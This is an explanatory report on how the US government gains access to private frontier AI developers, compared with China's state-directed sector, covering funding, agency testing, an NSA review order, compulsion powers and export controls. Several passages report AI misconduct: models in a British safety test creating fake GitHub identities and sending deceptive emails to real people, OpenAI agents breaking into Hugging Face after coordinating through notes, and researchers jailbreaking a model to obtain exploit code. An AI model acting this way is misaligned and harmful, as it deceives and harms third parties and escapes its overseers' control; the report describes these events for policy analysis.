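# US government access to private AI developers compared with state-directed technology sectors, and the consequences for national security

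## Who builds frontier AI and what access to it means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The best known are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In the United States, private companies build frontier models. The federal government does not own these companies and, for the most part, does not decide what they make. But it wants early knowledge of what a new model can do, the right to run the best models on its own networks, and sometimes a say in who else gets them.

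China has private AI developers too, among them Alibaba and DeepSeek, but its party-state has legal, political and financial means of steering companies towards state and military ends. Some Americans conclude that the United States has better models but less government control over them, and that this weaker control makes the country less secure. Others reply that the weaker control is part of the reason American models are better. Judging between these views requires knowing who builds the technology, which parts of the government want something from the developers, and what getting it would mean in practice.

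### Who builds the models and who pays

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a hand-picked database of notable AI models, chosen for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation. It lists 95 for 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), attributes 87 of these (91.6 per cent) to companies, five to companies and universities working together, one to a university working alone, and two to "other". Government has no category of its own, so state laboratories working alone probably built no more than two. The United States produced 50 of the models and China 30. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

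The list is incomplete, and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since a small model with a clever design can qualify. Even fewer developers work at the frontier, mainly because of cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the largest training runs of the time at about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and projected that runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> would be possible by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of advanced chips, about five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Belfield argued that no academic group, open-source project or start-up could raise that much. The projection assumes that more computing keeps producing better models. Two start-ups got around the funding barrier by taking money from large companies. According to Grogan (2026), in *The End of the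 Foundation Model Era*, Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic.

Federal spending on AI is small compared with private investment. Federal agencies spent about $5.9 billion on AI grants and contracts in 2024, the latest year for which Stanford HAI has figures. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, which Stanford HAI reports as a rise of 160 per cent on the year before. That implies roughly $110 billion of private investment in 2024, about nineteen times the federal total. Most of the federal money had little to do with frontier models. Some $5 billion was grants, chiefly from the National Science Foundation and the health department. Contracts and similar purchasing agreements came to $810 million, 74 per cent of it from the Department of Defense.

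Federal purchasing has grown since then. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts with effective dates between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, nearly 99 per cent of it for Defense. The larger figure is a sum of contract ceilings that agencies may never reach, and it omits contracts without "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. Even the full $91.8 billion is less than a third of what private investors spent in one year.

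Private investment in Chinese AI was only $12.4 billion in 2025. Stanford HAI warns that this figure is misleading on its own, because the Chinese state also invests through "guidance funds", which seek a financial return while serving official priorities. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, far too little to match American capital, but the total exceeds the $131.8 billion that private investors put into Chinese AI from 2013 to 2025. A Chinese AI company is therefore much more likely than an American one to have the state as an investor.

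By 2025, China had 85 AI supercomputers under public or mixed public-private ownership and North America had 41, according to Stanford HAI. These figures don't reflect the size of the machines, however, and private clusters hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

This reverses the pattern of earlier strategic technologies. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. After the war Congress made the government the owner of the country's fissile material, so the state did not have to negotiate access to the bomb. Early computing was a mixed case. The Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, and in the 1950s the Air Force's SAGE air-defence network made the military one of IBM's most important computer customers. IBM was a private company, but such an important customer can shape what its supplier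 builds. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, draws the contrast with AI, which industry mostly funds and develops for civilian purposes. The Pentagon is one buyer among many in that market and has to make itself attractive to AI firms.

The government also has less public information about how frontier models are built than it once did. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest systems.

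### Which US agencies want access, and why

The Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, has stated most fully what it wants. Its strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 committed it to giving three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every classification level (Department of War, 2026). The secretary wrote that the department could not work with models "months or years old". The department was to give users new models within 30 days of public release and make a supplier's ability to meet that schedule a main purchasing criterion.

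That is a steep demand, given that Microsoft once needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The fielding delay is the time between a model's existence and its routine use by a country's forces or agencies, and the Pentagon treats it as a military weakness in its own right. In the memorandum, the secretary judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as their makers intend.

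Commercial developers usually attach usage policies to their models, and some of these rule out military applications that the law permits. The department wants freedom from these restrictions as well as speed, so the secretary gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. This term lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, without further limits set by the developer.

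The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the same department but has a narrower interest. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both jobs, but threatens both if someone else has it. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which detects complex software flaws and works out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model had already found thousands of vulnerabilities.

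Two months later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a covered frontier model as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, as determined by the NSA's director. The process is voluntary. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and if it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had called for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE.

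Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, pointed out that an official under the secretary of war decides which models count, rather than a civilian body such as the Commerce Department, and that the process will probably run as a classified intelligence function with no public rulemaking. A company could therefore be judged by criteria it is not allowed to see. Civilian agencies still have a role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the Treasury, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alongside the NSA as founders of a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity, due by 2 July 2026, which is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

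The CIA and other intelligence agencies want language models because they collect far more recordings, images and foreign-language text than their analysts can get through, and a model can translate, sort and summarise this material at a scale no staff can match. The Pentagon has similar plans, including Open Arsenal, a project in the Department of War's memorandum that is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". These agencies cannot simply take out a subscription, because much of their material is not allowed on the public internet. Somebody has to install the model on a classified network, which for a closed model requires the developer's cooperation.

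The Commerce Department mainly seeks information. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements and is the industry's main point of contact in the government. In May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, because evaluators learn little about whether a model can attack a test network if it refuses to try.

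### Five forms of access

Here, "access" means whatever a government can obtain from an AI developer. It comes in five forms, and an agency can have one without another. For example, it may have tested a model but have no right to run it, or it may run a model every day without knowing what the developer will release next month. Saying only that China has more access and the United States has less hides these differences.

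- **Inspection** is testing a developer's model, before or after its release.
- **Disclosure** is being told by a developer of findings, incidents or plans.
- **Use** is running a developer's model for the government's own work, including military and intelligence work.
- **Direction** is deciding what a developer builds, releases or withholds, and for whom.
- **Ownership** is holding a stake in the developer, or title to the model itself.

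A government can get each kind of access by consent (the developer agrees without being paid), by purchase, or by compulsion (a legal order). The table gives an example for each combination, including some that are possible but have not happened.

| Form | Consent | Purchase | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | CAISI's testing agreements | Testing as a condition of a contract | A law requiring tests before release |
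| Disclosure | A developer briefs officials on a dangerous finding | A contract clause on reporting incidents | The reporting duty in a 2023 executive order, revoked in 2025 |
| Use | A developer lends a model to an agency | A licence to run a model on military networks | An order to supply a model |
| Direction | A developer and officials choose the first users together | A contract to build a model for classified work | Export licensing of model weights, under a rule rescinded in 2025 |
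| Ownership | A developer grants the state a stake | A state fund buys shares | Nationalisation |

The columns differ in how long access lasts. A developer can withdraw consent, while a contract is firmer but binds the buyer as well as the seller. Compulsion has so far been rather fragile in the United States, though it looks the most solid of the three. In January 2025, as Stanford HAI records, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had included reporting requirements for advanced models. In May it rescinded a Commerce Department rule that would have extended export controls to the weights of certain advanced closed models. (A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them has the model.) Both measures rested on executive action, so a new president could undo them without Congress.

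Some arrangements fit two rows. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 would count as inspection if officials only test the model, or as use if the NSA may also use it in its own work. The order leaves that question to a framework that agencies were to design with developers, subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements" that it does not specify.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, complicate the table further. Most frontier developers in the United States instead keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests through an interface. This was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models. It allows a developer to monitor what customers do, refuse certain requests or cut a customer off, none of which it can do once it has published the weights. Grogan concludes that open weights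 are, surprisingly, the best instrument of state control, because a government that holds them needs nobody's permission and cannot lose the model to a change in a vendor's policy. This argument is sound for the use of a model but weaker for other forms of access. A government cannot learn what a developer is building next by downloading its current model, and it cannot take the weights back from a rival that has downloaded them too. The argument also applies only to models that somebody has decided to publish.

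Regulation overlaps with access but is different from it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires American platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and China requires labels on AI-generated content. Neither rule gives the state a model to test or run. Other rules require companies to give the government information. Belfield sorted the demands that governments were placing on frontier developers in 2024 into four groups: giving notice of a large training run, describing the security around it, reporting large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. All four are forms of compelled disclosure. Belfield also suggested that a regulator could later decide whether a risky model may go on the market, which would be direction. A strictly regulated industry may therefore give its government very little access or a great deal,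 depending on what companies must hand over and what officials can decide.

"Partnership" is vaguer still, because it leaves open what the government gets. The Department of War uses the word for arrangements through which it hopes to benefit from private spending on data centres, and these could give it plenty of computing power but no say over any model. Belfield uses it for a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training with companies, which would bring the state close to ownership.

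### An unreleased model that can break into networks

Someone can have one form of access to frontier AI without having another. Suppose a company in San Francisco finishes training a new model and tests whether it can break into a replica of a bank's computer network that professionals have spent months hardening. The model does so overnight, without help. Nobody outside the company knows. The company plans to offer the model to a dozen security firms in six weeks and to the public a few months later.

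What the US government would learn depends partly on what the company chooses to share. The company could ask the NSA whether it has a covered frontier model, and it could let CAISI run its own tests with the safeguards off. It might do both, out of caution or patriotism or because it would like the government as a customer. If it does neither, the questions are whether any law requires it to report what happened on the replica, and whether a report would reach an official who can act on it. The company also might not have noticed if it had not happened to run that test.

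With thirty days of access to the model, the government might be able to find and repair weaknesses in some federal systems. The terms of access would determine whether the NSA could also use that time to look for weaknesses in foreign systems. After the thirty days, the government would need a contract to keep using the model, and the company might want limits that the Pentagon refuses to accept. It is also unclear how long it would take to get the model onto a classified network, or whether it would be the same version that broke into the bank.

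Officials might also want to delay a model's release until banks and power companies have patched their systems, or to keep the model from foreign customers permanently. Executive Order 14409 will not help them much, since its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence or clearance before release. They would need the company's agreement or some other legal power. Older statutes, written for factories and telephone networks, may or may not apply. Taking ownership of the weights would be more drastic, and it is unclear how the government would use them if the engineers who understood the model then resigned.

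If the same company were in Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters, Chinese officials might hear about the test sooner, through a legal duty, a state investor or a well-placed employee. China's policy of military-civil fusion seeks to draw civilian companies, universities and research into military development, but it is unclear whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, would be running the model six months later, or whether the model would work on the PLA's computers. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and it is also unclear whether anyone in Beijing would stop the company from publishing these in time.

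The answer to that last question depends on the answer to the first. Officials can order a company to withhold a model only if they know the model exists, and a company in Hangzhou with a valuable discovery and an uncertain future may have its own reasons not to tell them.

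## Testing models before release and disclosing findings to the government

US officials usually see unreleased models by agreement with their developers. The Commerce Department's CAISI has had testing agreements with developers since 2024. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a more secretive process centred on the NSA. Developers can also report findings to officials without handing over a model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026 after discovering weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

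### Voluntary testing at the Commerce Department

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service has pointed out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

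The agreements of 5 May 2026 brought in Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST attributed to the administration's AI Action Plan and directives from the commerce secretary. The announcement does not give the old or new terms, so it is hard to tell whether the two companies now offer the government more or less than they did in 2024.

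Developers supply models for testing, often with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI looks for what it calls demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so testers can use secret information when they need it to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is right. Developers may improve their products in response, but NIST describes these improvements as voluntary.

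CAISI has conducted more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not disclose how many took place before release or how long the testers had. Either number would be a better measure of access than the total.

Testing a model without its safeguards can be dangerous. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that does similar work, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards switched off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and is building new network controls and real-time monitoring. An agency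 that asks for models without safeguards therefore needs the engineers and equipment to contain them.

CAISI still publishes some results. It was renamed after President Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says it leads unclassified evaluations. The assessment featured there is of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI could download that model like anyone else and had no partner's confidential information to protect. An assessment of an unreleased American model would be more useful for judging whether the agreements work, but it would contain confidential material from the company that volunteered the model.

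### How Executive Order 14409 works

CAISI makes a separate agreement with each company, whereas Executive Order 14409 directed several departments to build a single process and gave the central decision to the NSA. That process is narrower than CAISI's work because the order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking.

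The order, as published on the White House website, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified set of tests with a threshold for covered models. The NSA's director determines which models are covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

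The Commerce Department is missing from that list, even though CAISI was already testing frontier models. The order does give Commerce a consulting role in designing the process, through the director of NIST. Washington Technology's *Trump signs executive order after postponement last month* (2026) compared the final text with a leaked draft and found that the reference to NIST's director was added late.

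The agencies also had to work with developers to design the voluntary framework for the government's 30 days of early access. The model then goes to the "other trusted partners," whom the developer and officials choose together to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order does not list the partners. It separately directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

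The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that gave the government a model three days before its partners received it would still comply. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Breaking Defense (2026) described the government and the partners as sharing one 30-day window before public release, but under the order's text the government gets access first. Officials could therefore have access to a model for much longer than a month before its general release if the partners have it for several weeks.

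A commentary in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* calls the cut from 90 days to 30 the only major difference from the version Trump had earlier declined to sign. It also objects to the secrecy because most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. The engineers who built a model may be unable to learn how the government judged it.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the 30-day review could be too short to identify some risks, that major developers could decline to take part, and that the criteria could be too narrow. It added that collecting sensitive model details on federal systems would attract attackers. Funding is also uncertain because the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year.

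Breaking Defense argued that developers cannot opt out of NSA oversight, because the order tells the agency to benchmark models whether or not their makers volunteer. This is right for released models, which the NSA can buy or download. It is less convincing for an unreleased model on a company's own computers, which the NSA cannot test until the company provides it.

Just Security, a law and policy forum, considered the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing a small concession, because the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. Under a standard clause, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that disputes the NSA's verdict on its model cannot base a lawsuit on the order itself.

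### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by the deadline but then refused to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. According to Nolan, the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Meta was not among the developers named in CAISI's May announcement, so its participation widened the government's reach, at least formally.

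Outsiders know the framework's contents only from press reports and unnamed sources. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk. That could be broader than the order's cyber threshold, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A group of administration officials will run the reviews, with no single agency in charge. They will keep submitted models in high-security environments and log access in detail.

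Under one reported provision, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, it would be a large concession, because companies use unreleased models in their own work. The phrase might also refer to government employees, and there is no way to tell without the document.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. This lets them test roughly what customers will get, but it also delays their review. A review at that stage would miss trouble that starts while a developer is still testing a model internally, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and its researchers traced the episode back to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes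 for one another in an internal software repository.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies were unlikely to submit their models to the NSA anyway, and American agencies can test the weights once they are public. The exclusion would matter more for American open-weight models. Developers cannot recall published weights, so testing before release is most useful for these models.

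American open-weight developers disagree about whether exclusion from government review helps them. Avoiding review could help them catch up with the leaders, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies working with open weights also do not know whether they could submit a model. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had less chance to find out because officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

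On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help the companies capture their regulator. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before legislating on the same subject.

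There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. If it were public, developers could train models to do well or badly on its questions, and foreign governments could learn which capabilities the NSA considers dangerous. The coalition accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. It asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Information such as how a small company applies seems less likely to help a foreign intelligence service.

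The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. At the end of September, the heads of the largest American technology companies had signed a separate pledge from the administration, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump called "morally binding". They promised internal controls and outside auditors to check that their models do not break into other systems. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* found no penalty for breaking the pledge. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and need not publish the findings.

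### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Developers often learn things the government needs to know before any official has tested the model. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed the clearest example so far in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

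The public first heard about the discoveries from the government. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told them to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the NSA's call the same day.

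The announcements confused even specialists. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, though independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Rumours also circulated that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint statement of 5 December as part of a coordinated effort to calm people. The statement made clear that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.

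People who think voluntary cooperation is enough can cite this case as strong evidence. Two competitors told the government about a finding of great intelligence value, restricted access to the finding, and tightened security around their most capable models. Officials had time to prepare guidance before the public knew. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised such cooperation as essential to national security.

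This evidence has limits. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding their exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot check whether that meant days or months. The government also seems to have learned of the weaknesses from the companies' own research, not from CAISI's or the NSA's testing of the models. And both companies had good reason to report them, because they rely on the same cryptography as everyone else and are now moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. A company would have less reason to tell the NSA about a discovery that was embarrassing for its own model or would delay a profitable launch.

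It also matters which agency receives the findings, because an undisclosed weakness could help the NSA read foreign communications. In the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret against the value of having it fixed. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security specialist, considers this process unbalanced. Soghoian wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. In this case the NSA warned people to move to safer algorithms, but neither it nor the companies identified the weak ones, so a bank or hospital has to act without knowing how exposed it is.

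Disclosing findings can also lead the government to direct companies' research. Citing a Reuters report of 6 December, Soghoian writes that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work. Soghoian thinks this is unwise and will not work. The companies had made a similar point the day before, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If reporting a weakness can lead the government to shut down a company's research, the next company to find one may wait longer before reporting it.

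### What private evaluators get

In some respects, private organisations now have more access to a frontier developer than the government's published arrangements provide for. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

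OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither CAISI's announcement nor Executive Order 14409 provides for officials to work inside a company in this way. Government testers receive a model and examine it. Someone inside the company can also watch how the company uses the model before launch, a period that a review of launch-ready models would miss. The evaluators' right to publish also lets people outside the company, including members of Congress, read their findings.

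Government testers can use classified information and consult intelligence and weapons specialists, and companies that join the framework may face probing questions about their training data and model design. Private evaluators have no comparable resources or public authority, and they depend on an invitation from the company they are examining. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners accurately describes daily access, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

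### What testing does not give the government

Testing a model does not give the government the right to use it for its own work. CAISI's agreements cover evaluation and research, and the executive order leaves the terms of use to the unpublished framework. An agency that wants its analysts to use a model every day still needs a contract, which the developer can refuse to sign.

Testing also gives the government no right to stop a release, but officials can ask a company to limit one. OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it began on 26 June 2026 with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given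 a broad release the "green light".

OpenAI consented to the delay, which lasted less than two weeks. But on 12 June the Commerce Department had placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI was bound to take note of this. How freely OpenAI agreed depends on what the government could have done if OpenAI had refused.

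## What US law lets the government compel

Washington can do more than ask AI developers for cooperation, contrary to a common complaint about American AI policy. In June 2026, a letter from the commerce secretary took two of Anthropic's models off the market the same evening. Congress has given presidents several powers that reach AI developers, most of them in laws written long before anyone trained a language model. But these powers suit some forms of access much better than others, and officials have tried few of them on a frontier developer.

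### Priority orders and compulsory reports

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep military orders from waiting behind civilian ones. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done repeatedly. Two of the act's powers matter for AI.

Under the first, the government can require a company to accept a contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. It must first find that the contract is necessary or appropriate to promote national defence, which Congress defined broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The act covers services as well as goods. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The government could therefore probably make a developer sell it time on an existing model, and could get computing power ahead of other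 customers when supply is short. It can also allocate scarce materials and facilities. But before it controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

The law is less clear on whether an order could make a developer supply something it does not sell, such as a model without its usual safeguards. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the act applies to anyone capable of performing the contract, and that removing the safeguards does not make the model a different product. Anthropic's chief executive,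 Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the act to make the company drop its limits on military use. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, so no court considered the question.

The act's second power lets the government demand reports and records, by regulation or subpoena, when it needs them to administer the act. President Biden relied on this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations had to report on the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order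 in January 2025.

Critics of the reporting duty argued that Congress meant the act to help presidents learn whether industry could meet military needs, not to let them supervise the safety of commercial software. That reading is reasonable, but the argument has weakened as the Pentagon has come to rely on frontier models, because military supply now depends partly on what their developers can make. The revocation did not change the statute, so a president could restore the duty by executive order, and the government would then receive test results that developers may now withhold.

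### Emergency, surveillance and secrecy powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so it could forbid a developer from serving customers in China. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule under the act that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

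The act is poorly suited to controlling what a developer offers to Americans. Congress excluded "informational materials" from it, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exclusion when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, holding that it does not authorise tariffs.

Surveillance law lets the government obtain information about an AI developer's customers, but not about its models. The FBI can ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order against a suspected foreign agent, and it can demand basic subscriber records through a national security letter without a judge's approval. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renews for a few years at a time, has let the government direct American communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad.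 A company that stores people's conversations with a chatbot probably falls under these laws. The NSA might therefore learn that a foreign intelligence service was using an American model to write malicious software, but not how much better the next model will be at the same task.

Secrecy orders are narrower still, because they apply only when someone has applied for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts a year, the agency can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 the NSA obtained one against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, but dropped it after a public outcry. An AI developer can avoid such orders by keeping its training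 methods as trade secrets. Ordinary classification is no substitute, since it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret no matter who develops it.

### The June 2026 controls on Mythos and Fable

Export controls have proved the most forceful of these powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". Commerce usually publishes its rules, but it can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company alone. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment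 to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company that receives such a letter has good reason to comply before disputing it.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners doing defensive security work. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models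 for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might be diverted to foreign military intelligence. According to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026), Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

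The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards ("jailbroken" it). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the problem (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

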